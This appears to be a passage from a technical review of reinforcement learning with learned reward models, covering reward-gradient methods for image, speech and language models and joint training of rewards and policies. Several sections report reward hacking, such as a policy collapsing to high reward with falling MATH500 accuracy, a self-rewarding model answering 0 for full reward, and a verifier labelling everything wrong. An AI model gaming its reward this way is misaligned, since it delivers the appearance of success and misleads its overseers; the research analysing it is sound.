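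Here $c(\tilde z)$ works as an action-dependent baseline, and the last two terms add back what it removes. All the terms containing $c$ cancel on average because $z$ and $\tilde z$ have the same distribution, so a poor relaxation makes the estimate noisier but not biased. The estimator needs three passes through the reward model instead of one. RELAX, which Will Grathwohl and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, replaces $c$ with a separate network trained to minimise the variance, so it also works when the reward has no derivative. However, like a critic, the extra network has to be updated as the policy and the reward change.

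### Image models

Image generators avoid the problem because their output is continuous. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of perhaps 50 steps, and the result of each step is a smooth function of the previous result. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes DRaFT, a method that backpropagates from the reward of the finished picture through these steps to the model's parameters. DRaFT raised scores from a network that rates pictures for beauty more than 200 times as fast as a policy-gradient method did.

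Backpropagating through only the last of the 50 steps gave better results than backpropagating through all of them, for the same number of updates. Each step multiplies the gradient by another matrix of derivatives, so the gradient can grow enormously over many steps. Training on the last step alone also changed how the model performed the earlier steps. DRaFT-LV, a low-variance version, repeatedly adds fresh noise to the finished picture, removes it, and sums the resulting gradients. Doing this twice per picture made training about twice as efficient for roughly 10 percent more computation.

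Later methods try to train the earlier steps without the exploding gradients. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, store the generated steps and recompute only a few of them with derivatives, so the gradient passes through at most one such matrix. SERF, from Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, doesn't backpropagate through the steps at all. It calculates the reward gradient at the finished picture $x_1$, adds noise to get a partly noisy picture $x_t$, and minimises

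$$\big\|v_\theta(x_t)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t)-\nabla R(x_1)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $v_\theta$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$ are the directions in which the trained and original models would move $x_t$. This assumes that a change to the noisy picture carries over unchanged to the finished one, which is only approximately true.

Passaro and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using PickScore, a model of which pictures people prefer, as the reward, and compared methods at similar PickScore values. One of those methods, adjoint matching, carries the reward gradient back through the sampling steps by solving an additional equation.

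| Method | PickScore | Agreement with the prompt (CLIPScore) | Distance from the original model's pictures (FID) | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.54 | 0.290 | – | 0.128 |
| DRaFT-LV | 23.42 | 0.274 | 221 | 0.063 |
| Adjoint matching | 23.31 | 0.293 | 192 | 0.059 |
| SERF | 23.45 | 0.297 | 145 | 0.095 |

DRaFT-LV raised PickScore about as much as SERF did, but its pictures were half as varied as before training and matched their prompts less well. All the methods use the same reward model's gradients, so much of the damage depends on how a method applies them. SERF took about three GPU hours. In a test with a different reward model, adjoint matching needed about 13 times as much training time for a comparable improvement. However, *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a version that converges up to four times as fast.

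### Language and speech models

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) applied the Gumbel-softmax to Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. The model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, in at most 64 tokens, and a reward model trained on 5,000 labelled reviews scored the continuations. After 250 updates, the average reward on test prompts was 0.763 with straight-through gradients, 0.617 with REINFORCE and a moving-average baseline, and 0.510 with PPO. The Gumbel-softmax without the straight-through step had an average reward of 0.590, and its gradients sometimes exploded.

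The result shows that reward gradients can move a language model quickly, but not that they improve its writing. The KL divergence from the starting model reached about 10 to 12, compared with almost zero for REINFORCE, but only the reward model scored the text. Nel also reports a gradient standard deviation of 0.003, against 0.050 for REINFORCE. Calculating either method's noise scale would also require its average gradient.

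Speech provides better evidence because a separate system can check the result. In *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025), a language model generates speech tokens, and other networks turn them into audio. The reward model estimates how well the intended text can be recovered from the tokens, and a Gumbel-softmax lets its gradient pass back through the tokens to the language model. When speech recognisers transcribed the finished audio, their error rate fell from 1.56 to 0.78 percent in Chinese and from 2.75 to 1.89 percent in English. In a second comparison, which started from a model fine-tuned on particular speakers, the Chinese error rate fell from 1.50 to 1.09 percent with reward gradients and to 1.27 percent with DPO.

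*Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared reward gradients with GRPO on another test set. The Chinese error rate fell from 4.28 percent to 3.42 percent with reward gradients and to 3.71 percent with GRPO. Speaker similarity fell from 77.6 to 77.0 with reward gradients and to 77.3 with GRPO.

Nel's method requires the policy and the reward model to share a vocabulary, and it can't use a reward that accepts only finished text, such as one computed by running a program. Blended tokens can also destabilise training. In *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which trains a language model to reason with such blends, raising the Gumbel temperature from 0.1 to 0.25 made training collapse, perhaps because the blends no longer resembled any embedding the model had learned.

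Other researchers leave the policy unchanged and use reward gradients only to improve individual answers. *∇-Reasoner* (2026) adjusts an answer's token logits with straight-through gradients while keeping the answer probable under the language model. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) adjusts how close each input to the reward model is to a real token rather than a blend of tokens, because blends make the reward model's ratings less reliable and real tokens make the gradients less accurate.

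### Right rankings with wrong slopes

A reward model trained on comparisons learns which responses are better, but the comparisons hardly constrain its slope at any one response. In the Gaussian example, suppose the true reward is $-(y-1)^2$ and the reward model adds a small ripple, $0.1\sin(100y)$. For actions drawn from the policy with $\sigma=1$, the model still ranks about 97 percent of pairs correctly. But its slope has the wrong sign at about 42 percent of those actions, because the ripple changes the reward by at most 0.1 but the slope by up to 10. The ripple raises the variance of the pathwise gradient from 4 to 54, while the variance of REINFORCE with the mean baseline stays at 18.

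The ripple averages out over a policy this wide. If $\sigma$ is 0.001, the ripple no longer averages out, and the policy settles on the nearest crest, at about 0.018 instead of 1. REINFORCE would settle there too, since the two estimators have the same average for continuous actions, but the pathwise gradient gets there with fewer samples. For text, the averages differ. REINFORCE never uses the reward's slope between tokens, so only relaxations risk a biased estimate like the −1.4 in the earlier example.

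Several results suggest that the danger is real:

- Clark and colleagues found that image models trained for beauty first improved and then produced nearly identical pictures. When they deliberately trained a model to make pictures of other animals that a classifier would label "cat", it added cat-like textures and left the animals' shapes mostly unchanged.
- *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) measured how sharply the reward changes near a picture. Greater sharpness went with lower human preference, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for another reward model.
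- *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) warns that a reward model's gradients for individual tokens can be noisy or inconsistent in meaning.
- Gao, Li and colleagues found that adding reward gradients to GRPO worsened the Chinese error rate to 3.78 percent, because some sampled speech repeated itself without ending and its gradients were harmful. Using the gradients only on samples with above-average rewards reduced it to 3.38 percent.

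In another test, Gao, Du and Zhang trained the speech model to aim for poor audio quality, a rating of 2 out of 5. The reward model's estimate from the tokens fell to 2.20, but a separate network rated the audio 3.77, almost the same as before. The speech model seems to have exploited an error in the reward model, but the networks that produce the audio also remove noise, so the tokens may really have been worse.

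In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) argue that most of a policy-gradient update to an image model is noise unrelated to the reward, and that this noise makes the model's style drift and eventually causes visible flaws. Their alternative generates two similar pictures and moves the model along the difference between them, in proportion to the difference in reward. It needs no reward gradient, and it reached higher rewards with fewer flaws than a GRPO-type method. In the speech experiments, GRPO deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500 steps, while training with reward gradients stayed stable.

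Changing the reward can limit how much a policy exploits steep slopes. The sharpness method replaces each picture's reward with the lowest reward found nearby, and *LeapAlign* (2026) stops increasing the reward once it passes a threshold. For text, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained reward models to resist deliberately misleading inputs. Judge models preferred policies trained on these reward models, even when the reward models predicted held-out data worse than ordinary ones did.

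In a reward-learning loop, a new offset doesn't affect pathwise gradients, and there is no baseline or critic to become outdated. But refitting can change slopes much more than rankings. Shifting the ripple by half its wavelength changes any action's reward by at most 0.2, yet it changes the total slope at $y=0$ from 12 to −8. A method such as SERF, which uses each stored gradient for several updates, would have to recalculate its gradients after every refit. Image GANs show that learning through a changing network can work, but the image, text and speech experiments described here all used fixed reward models.

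### Training on preferences or on the best samples

DPO removes both the reward model and the sampling. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so one can solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the constant and leaves

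$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\Big).$$

If the policy doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the implied reward gap at $\beta=0.1$ is 0.14. The loss has an ordinary derivative, and the only sampling noise comes from which recorded comparisons are in the batch.

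DPO has no separate reward model to rate the policy's new responses, so it needs new comparisons if people's judgements change or the policy starts producing unfamiliar text. A refitted reward model can rate any number of new responses. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) adds that DPO's derivation holds only for single decisions or environments without randomness of their own.

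Another option is to imitate only the best-rated of several responses, as RAFT does. This gives that response a weight of 1 in the gradient and the others a weight of 0. Only the ranking matters, so adding a constant to the rewards or rescaling them has no effect, but the update also doesn't reflect how much better the best response was. After the reward model is refit, a different response may be rated best. The learner can correct for this only if it kept all the responses and rates them again with the new model.

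### Perturbing parameters instead of actions

A learner can also add a small random vector $v$ to the policy's parameters, subtract it from them, and compare the expected reward $J$ of the two resulting policies:

$$\hat g=\frac{J(\theta+\epsilon v)-J(\theta-\epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}\,v .$$

This requires no derivative of the policy or the reward and saves the memory that backpropagation uses. But each comparison measures the slope in only one direction. If $v$ is Gaussian and $\epsilon$ is small, the estimate is $(v\cdot g)\,v$, and its noise scale is $d+1$ for a policy with $d$ parameters, even when the rewards are exact. A policy with a million parameters would need about a million perturbations to bring the standard error down to the length of the gradient.

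Zhang and Ying have people compare rollouts from the original and perturbed policies, and use these comparisons to estimate which policy has the higher expected reward, so they don't need a reward model. In their convergence bound, the error from using $M$ human judgements per pair of rollouts is proportional to $d^2\sqrt{\log M}/\sqrt M$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. If $d$ doubles, keeping that error the same takes at least 16 times as many judgements.

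If a learned reward rates the two policies, both ratings must come from the same version of the reward model, as with group baselines. Evaluating the many perturbations also takes time. If the reward model is refitted before the evaluations finish, the learner has to discard the earlier results, rate the earlier rollouts again with the new model, or average gradients of different rewards.

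## How well does joint training of reward and policy work today?

Several recent systems train the reward and the policy together without collapsing. In most of them, the reward model keeps receiving new labels from outside the policy, such as from a rater or known answers. Training often fails when a model supplies its own reward, and most of the evidence suggests that the cause is wrong rewards rather than noisy gradients.

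### Why developers keep updating the reward

A frozen reward model can become less accurate during training because the policy starts to produce unfamiliar responses. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) compares two versions of a system in which a verifier, a model that judges whether answers are correct, guides a generator. A frozen verifier's error rate climbed as the generator improved. When both models kept learning, the verifier's error rate fell and the system did better on all five benchmarks.

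A frozen model also gives the policy time to exploit its errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) works out when this starts to reduce accuracy. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of responses that it accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then $p(1-q)$, which changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,p(1-q)=(1-q)\,\dot p-p\,\dot q .$$

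If $p$ rises from 60 to 62 percent while $q$ rises from 10 to 15 percent, the reward goes up but the share of correct responses falls from 54 to 52.7 percent. This can happen even with exact gradients.

Developers can update the reward in stages or continuously. In periodic refitting, they train the policy against a fixed reward for a while, then collect new comparisons and refit the reward model. Yuntao Bai and colleagues did this in 2022 for an early helpful and harmless assistant, and Asghari and colleagues cite that work as evidence that periodic updates improve on a single round. *MetaRubric* (2026), a current example, bases part of its reward on a list of grading criteria that stays fixed for a stage of GRPO updates. It then adapts the reward to the errors in the policy's latest responses, but accepts a reworded criterion only if it passes a test on held-out cases.

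Periodic refitting leaves time for such checks. Continuous updating gives that up, but leaves the policy less time to exploit each error.

### A REINFORCE loop with a refit after every batch

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a continuous loop around a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts, and a rater chooses between two of them for each prompt.
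2. The reward model takes a gradient step on these 64 choices.
3. The policy learns from the compared pair and from the pair with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, using the updated reward model.
4. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 further prompts and learns from the two best-rated and two worst-rated, without any new choices.

A round therefore uses 2,048 responses but only 64 choices. The reward model makes this possible because it can score responses that no rater has seen. The team's best method without a reward model beat training on a fixed set of comparisons but did worse than this loop.

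The policy learns from each pair of responses $Y$ and $Y'$ in both orders. Each score's multiplier is the predicted winning probability minus one half, so the two multipliers are equal and opposite. Together they give the update

$$\Big(\sigma\big(r_\phi(Y)-r_\phi(Y')\big)-\tfrac12\Big)\big(s(Y)-s(Y')\big),$$

where $s$ is the score. For small reward gaps, $\sigma(z)-\tfrac12\approx z/4$, so this is proportional to the pairwise REINFORCE update that P3O also uses. For large gaps, the multiplier levels off. A gap of 0.1 gives 0.025, a gap of 1 gives 0.23, and no gap can give more than 0.5. If a refit makes every gap ten times as large, an update that had a gap of 1 only about doubles. A few extreme rewards therefore can't dominate a batch, although large scores still can.

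Subtracting one half also provides a baseline that never goes out of date. If the policy draws both responses at random, each has an average winning probability of one half, however recently the reward model changed. But the third and fourth steps select responses by their predicted reward. This strengthens the signal by widening the gaps, and it also favours responses that the reward model overrates.

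Comparing the policy with itself also means that a response's reward can change as the policy improves. A response that beats 80 percent of the policy's early answers may beat only 40 percent of its later ones, so its reward falls even if the reward model stays the same. *RRC* (2026) argues that such moving comparisons increase gradient variance and make training less stable, so it takes the rival responses from a fixed reference model instead. But once the policy beats these fixed rivals almost every time, all its responses earn nearly the same reward.

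### The late collapse and the small constant that prevented it

Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided or delayed the collapse, but left the policy weaker than their own method did. Their solution was to add a small positive constant $\epsilon$, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to every multiplier:

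$$p_\phi(Y\succeq Y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon .$$

It is surprising that adding the constant $\epsilon$ helped, because under ordinary REINFORCE a constant does not change the average update and usually adds noise. If gradient variance alone caused the collapse, $\epsilon$ should not have helped. Asghari and colleagues do not explain the collapse or say how large $\epsilon$ is.

Their sampling method suggests one possible explanation. At each step, the policy draws only from its five most probable tokens. Call this set $S$. If the score comes from the full distribution over the vocabulary, as their formula suggests, its average over random draws from $S$ is not zero but

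$$\sum_{v\in S}\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_\theta(S)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(S).$$

The nudge then raises the total probability of the five most likely tokens. Without the nudge, updates that make poor responses less likely could gradually shift probability to tokens that the policy never samples and the reward model never scores. No published experiment tests this explanation.

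The method also has a KL penalty, but the reference model moves. It is an *anchor*, a running average of the policy's parameters:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=\eta\,\bar\theta_t+(1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1}.$$

With $\eta=0.99$, for example, the anchor moves 1 percent of the way towards the policy after each batch. The anchor therefore mainly limits how fast the policy can change, whereas a fixed reference model limits how far it can change in total. A moving anchor suits a reward model that keeps learning about new behaviour, but it gives less protection if the reward model stays wrong for a long time.

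### Choosing which responses to compare

The full version of the method also selects which pair of responses the rater compares. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, which together increase its size by less than 5 percent. Each network is trained on the same rater choices but includes a fixed random part, so the networks' predictions continue to differ where there is little data. The rater sees the pair on which those predictions vary most, out of the 120 possible pairs among sixteen responses.

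Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt about the sentiment of a text. A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would teach the reward model almost nothing. Their method instead presents a choice between "positive" and "Neutral", which have different meanings.

They compared four approaches on up to 200,000 prompts:

| Approach | When the reward model learns |
|---|---|
| Offline | Once, from choices between the original policy's responses |
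| Periodic | After every 25,600 choices, restarting both models and using all the choices so far |
| Online | After every 64 choices, with random pairs shown to the rater |
| Uncertainty-guided | After every 64 choices, with the most informative pairs shown to the rater |

All three alternatives did much better than the offline approach. The uncertainty-guided version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline version with 200,000. By extrapolating the curves, the team predicts that a million choices would match a billion offline ones. That prediction extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many choices as the largest experiment used.

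The tenfold gain was measured with simulated raters. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human choices, made the choices during training and judged the final policies, so the evaluation can't show whether a policy learned to exploit that model's errors. The online versions also used the nudge, extra prompts and pairs with extreme rewards, while the offline version learned from random pairs. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the whole method than for frequent refitting in particular. Asghari and colleagues deliberately omit details needed to reproduce their results, and they report win rates but not gradient variance.

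### Cooper: new labels from a strict rule

Hong, Yan and colleagues (*Cooper*, 2025) tested joint training on mathematics problems with known answers. Their 1.5-billion-parameter reward model estimates whether the policy's response is correct, given the question and the known answer. They trained the policy with GRPO and updated the reward model at every step.

The new labels come from a program that compares answers by fixed rules. In a test, 96 percent of the answers it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63 percent of all correct answers, because it often could not parse unusual formats. Cooper therefore uses the program only where it is reliable. It takes a response the program accepts as the good example and has a language model rewrite that response to end in a wrong answer. If the program confirms that the new answer is wrong, the pair goes into the usual comparison loss.

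The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in percent.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.63 | 29.58 |
| Rule alone | 57.55 | 34.20 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.70 | 20.70 |
| Cooper | 58.05 | 34.88 |

With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy first reached 58 percent accuracy. Around step 120, accuracy dropped below 52 percent while the training reward jumped to almost 1. The size of the drop is uncertain because the training curve and the table show very different values for the frozen model, but both show a collapse. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

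Hong and colleagues did not measure gradient variance, but the rising reward and falling accuracy clearly indicate reward hacking. The reward model's accuracy on a standard test hardly explains the difference between frozen and joint training, since it was 89.4 percent for the frozen model that the policy exploited and stayed around 89.7 percent throughout joint training. An ordinary accuracy test is therefore little help in predicting whether a reward model can withstand a policy that is optimising against it.

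Cooper outperformed the rule alone by only half a percentage point. The experiment shows that updating a learned reward can make it safe to use, but not that it is much better than a reliable rule when one exists.

### Verifiers that learn alongside the policy

*RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training two language models, a generator and a verifier. The verifier writes a judgement of each step in a solution and then an overall verdict. It receives a reward when the verdict agrees with the known answer. The generator's reward combines the correctness of its answer with the verifier's judgements of its steps. Compared with rewarding only correct answers, this gave an average relative improvement of 25.5 percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

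Most of the generator's early answers were wrong, so the verifier initially learned to label everything incorrect. This quickly gave it a high reward but made its step judgements useless. The fix was to weight correct and incorrect solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, each correct one counts three times as much as a wrong one. This corrected an imbalance in the verifier's training data, so gradient noise is not needed to explain the failure.

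Joint training can also work when gradients pass through the learned network. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) trains a critic to predict whether a partly finished response will pass a check, then updates the policy in the direction that raises this prediction. The critic is updated a few times for each policy update to keep it current. After its initial training, only its small output layers change. This limits how much each critic update can alter the gradient, but also how much the critic can learn from new behaviour.

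Large production models use related methods. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, judges its own answers to open-ended requests, such as requests for research reports, against written criteria. To keep this judge accurate as the policy changes, Moonshot keeps training it on the policy's latest answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, according to the Kimi website. This works for research reports only if better judgement on the checkable problems carries over to reports.

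Such transfer can fail. In *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), a learned network rates the manoeuvres that a driving policy proposes, and the policy trains on the network's choices. The network ranked manoeuvres well in the cities it was trained on, but in Boston, which it had not seen, its false-positive rate was 38 percent instead of 16 percent, and its choices were worse than the policy's own. Refreshing the network in each round did not help, and its rankings in Boston then agreed even less with the true ratings than before the loop began.

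### Models that reward themselves

Without a rater or known answers, a model can be trained using agreement among its own answers as the reward. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, the policy answers each problem many times and earns a reward of 1 for every response that gives the most common answer. This often works at first because a model's most common answer is more likely to be correct than one answer sampled at random.

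Even a wrong vote can give many correct rewards, which also helps. Suppose eight answers are all wrong and only two of them match. The vote selects the repeated answer, so two responses wrongly earn a reward, but the other six correctly earn nothing. This protection disappears as the policy becomes more consistent. If all eight responses give the same wrong answer, all eight rewards are wrong.

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this decline in *CoVerRL* while training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with TTRL. The share of rewards that were correct fell from about 95 percent at first to about 80 percent. The share of problems on which the vote was correct stayed around 70 percent.

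GRPO makes it harder to recover. If a share $v$ of the responses agrees with the majority, then, as *JURY-RL* (2026) shows, the advantages are

$$\hat A_{\text{majority}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}},\qquad \hat A_{\text{minority}}=-\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}} .$$

| Share that agrees | Majority's advantage | Minority's advantage | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.33 | −3 | 0.09 |
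| 99% | 0.10 | −9.95 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

If the majority is wrong, a rare correct answer gets a large penalty. Once all the responses give the same answer, the policy stops learning from that problem.

Training can end with a model earning full reward for wrong answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that, after 846 training steps on science problems, gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated questions. In one case, its reasoning correctly found a mass of 68.4 grams, but it still answered 0 and earned the full reward because all its responses agreed on 0.

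*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why different problems end up with the same answer. Every problem contributes to the updates of a parameter that affects all answers in the same way, but only one problem contributes to the updates of a parameter specific to it, so adding problems strengthens the shared tendency. This fits earlier experiments cited in the paper, in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Gradient variance is an unlikely explanation for the reward hacking, because more problems would normally reduce noise.

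*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian et al., 2026) proves that the problem remains even without noise in the policy's updates. The proof follows the average update on a single question, with the many possible answers grouped into "correct" and "incorrect". The policy's chance of being correct rises to 100 percent if it starts above 50 percent and falls to zero if it starts below. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar result for the policy's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct.

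### Getting information from another model

Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by training two models, each rewarded for agreeing with the other's majority answer. In their simplified theory, both models become correct if their starting probabilities of being correct add up to more than 1, and both become wrong if the total is below 1. A model that is right 20 percent of the time can therefore learn from one that is right 90 percent of the time.

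This helps only if the models make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues paired models from different families and sometimes reworded the problems for one of them. Across twelve runs, disagreement between the two models had a correlation of 0.88 with improvement over TTRL. When they trained a Qwen and a Llama model together, reward variance and label accuracy held up, and both models ended about 22 percentage points above their TTRL versions on MATH500. With two other self-rewarding methods, which reward a model's confidence, reward variance shrank and responses became excessively long.

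Pan and colleagues instead trained one model to act as both generator and verifier. The verifier learns to accept the majority answer and reject the rarest one, and the system drops a problem when the verifier rejects the majority answer in most of its judgements. With the same Qwen3 model as before, more than 90 percent of the rewards stayed correct, and the share of correct labels rose from 75 to 88 percent. Across three models, final accuracy was 4.7 to 5.9 percentage points higher than with TTRL.

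Better rewards may not explain all of that gain. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model only to check its own answers improved its problem-solving about as much as ordinary training on problems. Pan and colleagues' model practised checking and correcting answers as well as solving problems, and that practice could have improved it even without better rewards.

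### Separating noise from wrong rewards

Most of these experiments measure accuracy or reward quality, so the role of gradient variance remains uncertain. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse that role mathematically in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reward combines a trainable generator that writes grading criteria with a trainable judge that applies them. They train one part at a time, and while the judge trains, it uses one stored set of criteria $c$ for each example.

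The variance of the judge's gradient has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)=\mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat g\mid c)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_c\big(\mathbb E[\hat g\mid c]\big).$$

Storing the criteria removes the second part of the noise from one update to the next. But if the stored criteria are poor, the judge keeps learning from them until the next phase, so some of the noise becomes a temporary fixed error. Xu and colleagues also prove, under an assumption about the size of the scores, that the generator's gradient has higher variance than the judge's. The proof supports their choice to train the judge first, but it does not show that alternating works better than training both at once, because it compares the gradients of two different networks.

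*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows how noise and wrong rewards can reinforce each other. Its agents earned a small extra reward for accurate predictions. When every attempt at a task failed, only this extra reward differed between attempts, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scaled up the tiny differences until they counted as much as success. The agents moved towards familiar, predictable situations and succeeded less often, so the extra reward dominated even more. All the runs with this normalisation collapsed. Groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts failed alike, but the total budget was constant, so the test does not show whether more samples would have helped.

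In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) directly tested whether a changing reward was to blame. They trained three versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter customer-service agent with penalties for breaking rules. A program detected violations in one version. In the other two, the agent's own model judged violations, with the judge frozen in one and changing along with the policy in the other. Both model judges caught every violation, but about 6 percent of the violations they reported were false alarms.

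Violations averaged 0.38 per episode with the program, 0.94 with the changing judge and 0.93 with the frozen one. The policy completed no tasks with either judge. Li and Shi conclude that false alarms caused the failure, not the changing reward. Training also failed with the frozen judge, so a changing reward was not necessary for failure in this case. But this doesn't establish that false alarms were the cause, because no run added the same number of false alarms to the program's penalties. The evidence is also thin, with three runs per version. The program's average success rate was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give.
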